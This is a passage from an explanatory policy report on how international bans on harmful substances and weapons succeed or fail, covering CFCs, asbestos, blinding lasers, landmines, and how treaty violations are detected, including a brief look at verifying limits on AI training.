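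Neither the treaty nor the American tax covered products other than matches. In the 1920s, three American factories were still putting white phosphorus into small fireworks, and Ward lists young children who died after mistaking them for sweets. One manufacturer wrote to the government in 1925 that he wanted a federal ban but felt compelled to continue until his competitors stopped. The match makers had given the same reason about fifteen years earlier. In Britain, eleven people developed phossy jaw between 1915 and 1918 at the factory that made the phosphorus.

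### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. They were not flammable and did not poison the people who handled them, so they seemed unusually safe. But they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The damage is the same wherever the gas escapes, so no country could protect itself by banning CFCs only within its own borders.

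*What does it take to ban a thing?*, a collection of cases posted online by a self-described non-expert, quotes several accounts of how the CFC industry came to accept a ban. Eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s, mainly in the United States, Britain, France and Japan. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only 3% of its sales. The United States had banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, which encouraged companies to look for alternatives. American business opposed a wider ban until 1986. By then DuPont had developed substitutes, and the US government began to press for a wider ban. European governments resisted until their own companies had substitutes too.

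The post concludes that companies oppose a ban while it would cost them money and support it once they would profit. The dates fit this explanation but do not prove it. Scientists reported the strongest evidence of harm, the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, in 1985, within about a year of the new products' arrival, and DuPont may have responded to both. The post also credits consumers and Greenpeace with forcing companies to develop alternatives, and mentions a CFC-free refrigerator that Greenpeace commissioned. But that project began in 1992, so it cannot explain why states agreed to the treaty five years earlier. Consumer boycotts of CFC products came before the treaty and are a more plausible influence.

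Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later revisions turned the cut into a phase-out. It could take effect only after at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the main users had to ratify. It took effect in January 1989.

Unlike the Berne treaty, the Protocol set stricter trade rules for non-members than for members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later rules extended the restrictions to exports and to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members could still trade these things with each other during the phase-out. A country outside the Protocol therefore lost this trade unless it joined or showed that it was already following the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg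 read Wagner's results as showing that this restriction led some countries to join because others had. Members also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided that this was impractical.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. Many still had reason to hesitate, since they had done little to cause the problem and would have to pay for new equipment. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra costs of switching. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Ratification did not guarantee compliance, and in 2018 scientists found new emissions of CFC-11 that the rules prohibited.

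The first substitutes also caused problems. HCFCs still destroy ozone, though much less of it, and members agreed in 1992 to phase them out as well. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and members added them to the Protocol in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. Greenpeace's refrigerator had used hydrocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer, and more than a billion refrigerators now use them. The original ban specified what manufacturers had to give up but let them choose the replacement, and the chemical companies had a commercial interest in selling their own substitutes.

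### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and strengthens cement. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* summarises the World Health Organization's position that chrysotile fibres cause several cancers and the lung disease asbestosis, and that all countries should ban the mineral. Other fibres can replace it in most building materials. The International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile"'s *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019) instead calls chrysotile the safest commercial fibre and says its combination of properties is unique.

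The European Union, Australia and many other countries have banned asbestos. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2025) estimates that world consumption fell from about 2 million tons in 2000 to between 1.1 and 1.4 million tons a year from 2015 to 2024. Most of this now goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other construction materials in Asia, and the agency expected consumption to stay steady.

National bans have also been hard to make final. In 1991, a US court of appeals overturned an almost complete ban on asbestos that the Environmental Protection Agency had issued two years earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026). The agency banned chrysotile, a form of asbestos, in March 2024, giving some producers up to 12 years to phase it out. Industry groups challenged that rule in the same court. They then withdrew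 their claim that the agency had overestimated the risk, but still argued that it had gone too far in banning chrysotile at chemical plants (Rodgers, *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*, 2026). The case was still pending in early July 2026.

Brazil is in much the same position as Sweden was with matches. Its Supreme Federal Court ruled against asbestos in 2017, and the country's producer then asked the court for permission to resume mining for export only (USGS, 2020). In August 2021, a lower court ordered the producer to stop mining and exporting immediately (USGS, 2022), but Brazil still produced almost 167,000 tons of asbestos in 2024.

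The international dispute is about a much weaker measure than a ban. Under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters of a listed hazardous chemical must make sure the importing country knows the risks and has agreed to accept it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 May 2025* (2025) records Norway reminding other members, in a debate on a pesticide, that listing is not a ban. Members have agreed since 2006 that chrysotile asbestos meets the criteria for listing, but adding it requires consensus, and a few states have objected every time.

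The objectors' names come from press reports for 2011 (Insurance Journal), 2013 (The Irish Times, *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*) and 2017 (Chemistry World). The names for 2015 come from a report carried by IPEN, a network of environmental groups, and those for 2019 from the pro-chrysotile alliance's own statement. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) covers the most recent meeting.

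| Meeting | States that opposed listing chrysotile |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam and possibly others |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2015 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
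| 2019 | Cuba, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |

Attempts in 2022 and 2023 also failed. In 2025, Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Belarus, India, Kyrgyzstan and Laos said chrysotile was important to their economies. Zimbabwe asked for a delay until new evidence was available.

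Mining explains the most persistent opposition to listing. USGS (2026) estimates that Russia mined 310,000 tons in 2025 and Kazakhstan 250,000, together 58% of the world total of 960,000. The Russian figure may be too low. The previous year's USGS edition put Russian output at 600,000 tons, and *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), by the campaign group IBAS, quotes newer data indicating that production was at its typical level. Zimbabwe produced little or nothing while it opposed listing from 2013 to 2019, but a company there was trying to reopen a mine that could yield 75,000 tons a year. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, the year after its last mines stopped production.

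Other states fit less well. China mined about 250,000 tons in 2025 but does not appear among the opponents, perhaps because the rule concerns trade and would not affect asbestos a country uses itself. Brazil exports asbestos but supported listing in 2025. India opposed listing and Malaysia supported it, although both import chrysotile. CNA's *'Not rocket science'* (2026) reports that Malaysia still had no full ban in January 2026. India's opposition is also odd because its own regulations classify asbestos as a hazardous chemical, according to the campaigner Krishna (2025) in *COP-12 of Rotterdam Convention keeps inclusion of chrysotile asbestos in Annex III*.

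Producers fight the listing of chrysotile even though they could still sell it once listed. Allan and colleagues report a possible reason from Solidar Suisse and some trade unions, who suggested that the industry cites the failure to list chrysotile as a sign that people can use it safely, and so avoids health labels. If so, producers would lose customers if chrysotile were listed.

In 2023 supporters tried to get around the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus, which would bind only the states that ratified it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) reports that the proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. Kazakhstan has proposed the opposite remedy, allowing members to drop an item from the agenda if they have not settled it after three meetings, according to HEJSupport's *Outcomes of the Triple Conference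 of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions*. Belarus, a new member, helped to block chrysotile at the 2025 meeting. The next meeting is tentatively set for April 2027 in Panama City, with chrysotile again on the provisional agenda (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

### Whether states only ban what nobody needs

| | White phosphorus | CFCs | Chrysotile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Less than 5% dearer | New chemicals, some of them also harmful | Other fibres for most building materials |
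| Producers | Patent holder willing to share the substitute | Few companies, which could sell the substitutes | Mining companies with no stake in the substitutes |
| Trade rule | No imports from any country | Restrictions on trade with non-members | No agreement, even on requiring consent to imports |
| Decision rule | Each state joins for itself | Each state joins for itself, and two-thirds of members can tighten existing controls | Any member can block a listing |

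The decision rule partly explains why chrysotile fared differently. Sweden could stay out of the Berne treaty, but it could not stop Germany and France from adopting it. In the Rotterdam Convention, Russia can prevent more than 160 other members from adding a chemical to the list. Members also failed to list methyl bromide in 2025, although the Montreal Protocol already controls it. The repeated failures to list chrysotile are therefore weak evidence of how many governments want to restrict it. A separate treaty without a veto could presumably attract many of them, but without the main exporters it might largely repeat bans that its members already had.

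Producers' interests also matter, and a substitute does not always change them. A chemical company can switch to making the substitute, as DuPont did. The owner of an asbestos mine has only asbestos to sell, and better roofing fibres make the mine worth less. This would explain why CFC producers came to support a ban once substitutes arrived, while substitutes for asbestos have not persuaded Russia or Kazakhstan to support one.

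Some industrial substances were banned even though they were useful. Customers preferred the cheaper phosphorus matches, and refrigeration depended on CFCs. *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a journalist's claim that armies accept bans on weapons they do not need and resist bans on effective ones. This claim is wrong for industrial substances if it means that the banned thing was useless. A commenter on the same page asks a more careful question, which is whether anyone has ever banned a very profitable technology that had no alternative with at least 90% of its value. None of the three cases in this section is a clear example of such a ban.

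A possible counterexample is fenthion, a pesticide that some African countries use against quelea, birds that eat crops. Members of the Rotterdam Convention listed it in 2025 after ten years of disagreement. Some delegates suspected that nobody still made it, but an experienced observer told Allan and colleagues that it was still in production and use. Its earlier defenders had worried about the lack of alternatives. However, the listing still allows countries to import fenthion if they consent to it.

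A ban, or the prospect of one, can also make a substance easier to give up, as it helped to do with CFCs and white phosphorus. DuPont had more reason to invest in substitutes after the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Diamond offered to share its patent only if the law prohibited white phosphorus.

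## Bans on a single weapon: how scope and military value decide who joins

Weapons are a harder test than industrial chemicals of the suspicion that states ban only what nobody needs, because giving up a useful weapon may mean losing a war rather than customers. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted bans on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, on lasers that blind permanently and on chemical weapons. None of the three has joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The usefulness of each weapon and the wording of each ban help to explain the difference.

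### How each treaty defines its weapon

The 1980 rule on fragments is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. It concerns fragments such as glass shards, which surgeons have trouble removing because they do not show up on an X-ray. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), a West Point commentary, explains that the protocol covers only weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with such fragments. Armies can still use ordinary shells that throw metal.

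The laser ban, the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), is also a CCW protocol. It forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. Members may not transfer such lasers to anyone, but the text does not ban making or storing them. Members may also use lasers for other military purposes, including attacks on optical equipment, even if this blinds people as "an incidental or collateral effect". The ban protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not the eyes of a soldier looking through binoculars. Blindness counts as permanent only if the person has no prospect of recovery and sees worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. Someone with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 200.

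The 1997 mine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty sound more absolute. Their members promise "never under any circumstances to use" the weapon, or to develop, make, stockpile or transfer it. CNAS points out that the drafters put the complicated exceptions in the definitions, apparently because they understood that a complete prohibition stigmatises a weapon more.

An anti-personnel mine is one that a person sets off by stepping on it, touching it or coming near. Mines that a soldier fires by remote control are lawful, and so are anti-tank mines. Crootof (2015) notes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that an anti-tank mine remains lawful even with an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when someone tampers with it. A cluster munition scatters small bomblets, and those that fail to explode at first can injure civilians after the war. The definition of a cluster munition leaves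 out weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself.

Chemical weapons need a different approach because many of the substances are dual-use. Chlorine, for example, was a weapon in the First World War but is also used to purify drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore covers toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", which include industry, medicine, research and policing. An annex lists particular agents, but the purpose test also covers new, unlisted ones.

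Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, sorts past prohibitions by whether they are based on a weapon's physical description, function, effect or use. She lists the laser ban under both description and effect, so drafters can combine these categories.

The choice of wording has mattered most for new weapons. In 1899, states meeting at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas. The ban did not cover canisters, so Germany used them in its early gas attacks. In 1907, another Hague declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons and "by other new methods of a similar nature". Crootof suggests that more states might have ratified it without the broad second phrase. CNAS concludes that a ban on a new weapon works better when it specifies what the weapon is intended to do, as the laser protocol does, than when it relies on technical details that may change.

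The figures for the fragment and laser protocols in this table come from *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the membership list kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The figure for mines comes from CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* and predates several European states' moves in 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty.

| Ban | Members | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|
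| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | 121 (March 2025) | Iran, North Korea, Syria |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 193 (2024) | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | 111 (March 2025) | Iran, North Korea, South Korea, Syria |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | 164 (about 2018) | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 112 (2024) | China, Israel, Russia, United States |

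The two CCW protocols have fewer members than the mine treaty, but most of the states missing from them are not major military powers. The protocols have been more successful than the mine treaty at attracting major military powers, although they would look less successful by a count of members alone.

### What makes a weapons ban likely to succeed

Crootof studied past bans to judge whether a ban on autonomous weapons would succeed, and concluded that it probably would not. Crootof identifies eight conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, meaning that states adopt it and it limits use of the weapon. The table applies these conditions to lasers and mines.

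| Condition | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon causes needless suffering | Yes, if a milder laser does the same job | Campaigners said so |
| It cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians | Mostly no, since someone aims it | Yes, though the United States exempts mines that switch themselves off |
| It is ineffective | No | Disputed |
| Other means can achieve the same end | Yes, lasers that dazzle temporarily | Partly, such as mines fired by remote control |
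| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | Clear, with exceptions in the definition |
| Earlier rules exist | None specifically on lasers | CCW rules on mines |
| The public and campaigners care | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Enough states are committed | Yes, including the major powers | Most states, without the major powers |

The first two conditions rarely decide the outcome. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cause needless suffering or cannot be aimed, and campaigners have made one or both of these claims about nearly every weapon they wanted to ban. States can also disagree in good faith. The United States, for example, argues that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, are not indiscriminate.

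A weapon's effectiveness matters more. Crootof finds that most failed bans targeted weapons that were very effective and could do something nothing else could. The clearest case is the submarine, which Britain tried and failed to outlaw in 1899 and again after the First World War. States agreed instead that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the ship's crew and passengers were safe, and nearly all the major naval powers accepted this rule in the 1936 London Protocol. But a submarine depends on stealth, so it cannot escort a captured ship to port, and it has no room for extra people. In the Second World War, every state with submarines except Japan broke the rule.

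The eighth condition, that enough states are committed to the ban, is close to circular, because the other conditions are supposed to explain that commitment. Crootof adds that commitment can build on itself as each government sees others join. This fits the tipping points in Barrett's trade model, though military rivals have more to fear from moving first than trading partners do. The list comes from the same bans it explains, so its fit with them is weak evidence that it would predict a new case. Crootof does not claim that the eight conditions are exhaustive or try to weigh them against each other.

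In the CNAS study, Scharre and Lamberth combine Crootof's list with a similar one by the legal scholar Sean Watts and reduce both to whether a ban is desirable and whether it is feasible. A ban is desirable to a state if the weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value, because the state would then rather stop its enemies from having the weapon than keep it. A ban is feasible if not too many states have to take part and they can agree on a clear line, comply with it in practice and see whether others are complying. The submarine rule failed on feasibility because no captain could follow it without giving up the advantage of a submarine.

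Blinding lasers do well on both questions. Mines do worse, partly because so many states and armed groups can make them that a ban needs wide participation. But an army can obey the mine treaty by leaving its mines in storage until it destroys them, without having to make difficult judgments during battle, as a submarine captain did. CNAS finds that complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon against only some targets.

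The synthesis explains chemical weapons better than usefulness alone does. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because of their unique military value. Gas also has military value, because even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot accurately. CNAS argues that most states still forgo gas because of the suffering it causes and because their enemies could respond in kind. This restraint has sometimes failed when the victims could not respond. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind, and the Syrian government used it against its own people. Others think chemical weapons are of little use to powerful armies with newer weapons. Each explanation could be true of some states.

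"Perceived horribleness" has the same weakness as perceived harm in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's typology, because an analyst can infer it from the ban it is meant to explain. Scharre and Lamberth concede that it is not obvious why blinding someone with a laser is worse than killing them. States have treated poison as especially repugnant since ancient times, again without an obvious reason. Past prohibitions seem to make later ones easier. This helps predict bans on things that resemble poison, but it is less useful for a technology without a precedent.

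### Why no army has used blinding lasers

By November 2015, no member had broken the laser ban and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in war, according to *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). One explanation is that armies never much wanted the weapon. The other is that they would have bought it if not for early stigma and the ban's narrow text.

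Bruun leans toward the first explanation. She observes that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons in which states have shown no military interest, such as permanently blinding weapons. Crootof makes a weaker claim. Blinding an enemy soldier may well be effective, but an army can often get the same result with a dazzler that the ban leaves lawful. American troops used dazzlers in Iraq in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

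The history suggests that some states were interested in blinding lasers before the ban. In the mid-1990s, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that manufacturers were about to produce and export them on a large scale, for no more than the price of an ordinary rifle. In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, opposed any protocol on them. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports his argument that a protocol would interfere with legitimate battlefield uses of lasers, and that this outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later the conference adopted the protocol by consensus.

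Blinding lasers did not become less useful in those nine months, so low military value alone cannot explain why the American position changed. The wording probably helped, because Matheson's stated objection was about legitimate lasers and the final text explicitly exempts them.

But an earlier narrow proposal had failed. In 1988 Sweden proposed a ban that would have allowed lasers for measuring distances and finding targets, lasers that produced a flash, and even blinding that resulted incidentally from these uses. According to an American legal memorandum reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, Sweden put the idea to delegates in Geneva in April and to a special session of the UN in June, and failed both times. Its proposal was broader than the 1995 protocol in one respect, since it would have outlawed lasers as anti-personnel weapons altogether. The protocol bans only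 lasers designed to blind permanently and still permits lasers that kill, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre".

Public pressure had also grown by 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* describes an ICRC campaign that used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In June 1995 the European Parliament declared deliberate blinding contrary to "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban, so it has an interest in crediting public pressure.

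It also describes an argument based more on self-interest than on stigma. At an ICRC meeting in 1991, experts predicted that rich countries would have these lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, after which cheap, portable lasers would spread to repressive governments and terrorists. According to Human Rights Watch, this prediction helped persuade military officials that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everyone did. In the terms of the ten-state example, they feared rivals more than they hoped for an advantage, and a ban can relieve that fear if everyone joins.

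The two explanations overlap, because what an army gives up under a ban depends on how the drafters define the weapon. The major powers would almost certainly have refused a ban on all military lasers, which would have taken away rangefinders and bomb guidance. The actual text required them to give up little, which helps to explain why the ban has lasted without inspections. The campaign and the fear that the weapon would spread better explain why states adopted the ban when they did.

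An American programme offers a little evidence that the stigma had an effect beyond that of the treaty's text. The United States cancelled development of its Laser Countermeasure System in October 1996, reportedly under pressure from opponents of blinding weapons, even though the treaty's exemption for attacks on optical equipment might have allowed such a system. But armies cancel projects for many reasons, and one case is not enough to isolate the effect of stigma.

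Medical progress could narrow the ban. A critic writing on Just Security disputes the ICRC's claim that blindness from lasers allows no recovery, and points to rapid advances in treating blindness. The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable. If doctors learned to restore sight after a laser injury, the injury might no longer meet that definition, although soldiers without access to the treatment would stay blind.

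### Consensus or a breakaway treaty

The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol, just as Russia and a few others have blocked the listing of chrysotile. According to the Lieber Institute's commentary, the CCW can therefore act as a "regulatory ceiling", with the most reluctant member setting the limit. The commentary's main example is mines. In 1996 the members tightened their rules on how armies lay, mark and clear mines, but could not agree on a ban. The governments that wanted a ban worked with campaigners to negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, and adopted it in 1997. Reluctant states could not veto this treaty but were free not to join.

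Two sets of rules therefore apply to the same weapon. The CCW's amended mine protocol had 107 members in March 2025. UNODA's table for June 2024 lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea among them, none of which has joined the mine treaty. The protocol is weaker than the treaty and has fewer members, but it binds the states that most wanted to keep the weapon.

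Something similar happened with cluster munitions. In 2003, CCW members agreed on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions after a war, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Five years later, a separate group of states adopted a full ban on cluster munitions without them. Crootof found that Israel, Georgia, Syria, Ethiopia and several other recent users had also stayed out as of April 2015.

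Bruun cites the campaign group Article 36, which says that the CCW has yet to show it can deal with weapons of "actual military relevance". The laser ban is a partial exception at best. But this limit comes from what the major powers want as much as from the CCW's consensus rule, which prevents a strong ban only when a state with a veto still values the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention also came out of a consensus forum, and it bans a weapon that the United States and Russia held in large quantities, but by then both wanted the ban.

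A breakaway treaty can achieve more when its members benefit from their own restraint. An army often lays mines on its own territory, so a government that gives them up protects its own people whether or not the United States joins, much as a country that banned phosphorus matches protected its own workers. Soldiers are safe from blinding lasers, however, only if their enemies give them up. But a government that expects a larger neighbour to invade may decide that mines protect its people better than a ban does. The moves to leave the mine treaty in 2025 followed a sharp rise in such fears in Europe.

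Supporters of breakaway treaties also hope to influence the states outside, and there are signs that they succeed. In 2014 the United States, which had not joined the mine ban treaty and still argued that mines were useful, promised to stop making and acquiring banned mines and to use them only on the Korean peninsula. A new administration dropped that policy in 2020, which shows how easily a state outside a treaty can reverse such a policy.

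Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. In 2015, Crootof judged that a ban on them was out of reach. Two years later a large group of states adopted one, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. CSIS reports that the United States had warned NATO allies, in a leaked memo of October 2016, that such a ban could have "wide-ranging" effects on security relationships. The memo suggests that the United States thought a treaty could harm its interests even if it did not join, though this concern falls far short of disarmament.

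### What an exemption buys and what it costs

Drafters can also try to bring in reluctant states by exempting what those states most want to keep. Crootof thinks the United States might have joined the mine treaty if the other governments had accepted the exceptions it asked for. It stayed out partly because it and South Korea had laid mines in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The other governments refused the exceptions, so the treaty kept a uniform rule but went ahead without a major military power that had been among the first to call for a ban.

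They might have been right, because if one state could keep its mines on account of a dangerous neighbour, others in the same position could have asked to do the same, and a list of exempt borders would have done little to stigmatise the weapon. But an American signature would have put pressure on other holdouts. Crootof notes that the status of a ban's supporters matters as well as their number.

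The cluster munitions treaty went further to accommodate its members' ties with outsiders by allowing their forces to join operations with a non-member that might use cluster munitions. Without that provision, the American allies that joined would have had to choose between the treaty and fighting alongside the United States. The drawback is that a member can contribute to a campaign in which its partner uses the weapon. The exemption for weapons with a few heavy, self-destructing bomblets favors countries that can afford them. Those countries keep most of the military benefit, while poorer armies give up the cheaper weapons.

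A softer definition can also leave out a weapon that causes much the same injury. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers those "primarily designed" to set fire to things or burn people. White phosphorus burns skin severely, but armies also use it to make smoke, and a shell designed for smoke arguably falls outside the protocol even when it burns people. The laser protocol avoids this problem because it bans lasers designed to blind even if blinding is only one of their functions. But it covers only lasers designed to blind, so an army that blinded soldiers with a targeting laser could say it had been aiming at their equipment.

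The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would cease to bind them if another state broke it. They could therefore join and still be able to answer a gas attack with gas. But the condition also gave them a reason to keep stocks of gas, which the protocol did not forbid. The protocol offered the least protection to countries with no gas of their own.

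The Chemical Weapons Convention ended that arrangement by banning the stockpiles too, but it kept an exemption for police. Governments that relied on tear gas to control riots could join without changing how their police worked. The risk of a loose exemption became clear in 2002, when Chechen fighters took almost a thousand people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces pumped in a chemical, probably a form of fentanyl, and killed 129 hostages, according to Stanford Law School's *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* (2016). The article discusses whether the fault lay with the principle of using such a chemical or with the way the troops released it, since they may not have realised how concentrated it would be near the vents. In 2021, 19 years after the siege, the convention's members narrowed the exemption by voting to treat the spraying of chemicals that act on the central nervous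 system as inconsistent with law enforcement.

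## How violations are detected, from factory gases to AI training

A state that has joined a ban may still do better by breaking it in secret. Suppose a violation is worth G to the state, other states detect it with probability p, and the state then loses L through penalties, lost trade or retaliation. If the state cares about nothing else, it complies when

pL ≥ G

With a gain of G = 5 and a loss of L = 20, the probability of detection, p, must be at least 0.25 to deter the state. A loss of 40 would lower that minimum to 0.125, while a loss of less than 5 would not deter the state even if detection were certain. These results assume that a violator keeps its gain after detection. If it loses the gain when detected, the condition becomes pL ≥ (1 − p)G, and p need only reach 0.2 when L = 20.

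Other states can deter a violation without detecting it immediately. If they have a 10% chance of detecting it each year, independent of other years, their total chance is 19% after two years, 27% after three and about 41% after five (1 − 0.9⁵). The 10% rate would therefore deter a violation that needs three years to pay off, but not one that pays off in two. Training a large AI model takes months. At the same yearly rate, other states would have about a 5% chance of detecting a six-month training run before it ended, and the loss from being caught would have to be nearly 20 times the gain from the violation to deter it.

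### How scientists detected new CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol restricts CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Its members had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and they reported that they had made almost no CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as the foam ran out. Scientists therefore expected the amount in the atmosphere to fall faster and faster.

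Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in CFC-11 concentrations at remote measuring stations had slowed. The concentration fell steadily by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

A slower decline in CFC-11 could mean that someone was releasing more of the gas or that the stratosphere was destroying less of it. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown by 50%, which suggested new emissions. Measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii also suggested this, because after 2012, autumn air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large quantities, a correlation that had not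 existed before.

A simple model of the atmosphere put average emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000. More detailed simulations, which included changes in the winds, suggested the true increase could be as little as half that, but they could not reproduce the measurements without some increase.

Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent sources. Old foam could explain the result only if its leak rate had doubled in 15 years. Demolished buildings should have released the gas first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, yet American emissions seemed to be falling. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not much, and they would capture most of it. The best remaining explanation was unreported production.

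In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) located the source of much of the increase. They estimated where the gas had come from by combining frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with a model of how air moves. Eastern mainland China had emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because many regions have too few measuring stations.

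The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible either. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities had also found and closed some illegal plants.

In 2021, scientists reported that the increase in CFC-11 emissions had reversed. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the violation. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Publicity and Chinese enforcement probably contributed, although inspectors found far less illegal production than the atmospheric data implied. Emissions of a related chemical, carbon tetrachloride, dropped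 a year or two before those of CFC-11, so CFC-11 production may have begun to fall before the first paper appeared in May 2018.

The violation went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and much of the new gas is still in foam that will leak for decades. A smaller violation might have escaped notice, because with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 3,000 would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. According to the University of Bristol, the Protocol's members responded by taking steps to expand atmospheric monitoring.

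Researchers could measure the air in Korea, Japan and Hawaii without China's permission. AI training uses electricity and gives off heat, but measuring these from another country doesn't reveal what a computer is calculating.

### Inspections for chemical weapons and none for biological ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare their chemical weapons stocks and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A member that suspects another of hiding something can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Chemical companies accepted the inspections after pressing for limits that would protect their trade secrets.

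The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Members later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

The chemical and biological weapons conventions differ partly because the weapons do. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, which someone has to make and store. A biological programme can start from a vial, and the equipment for growing a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon. An inspector might visit a laboratory involved in a weapons programme and see nothing illegal that day.

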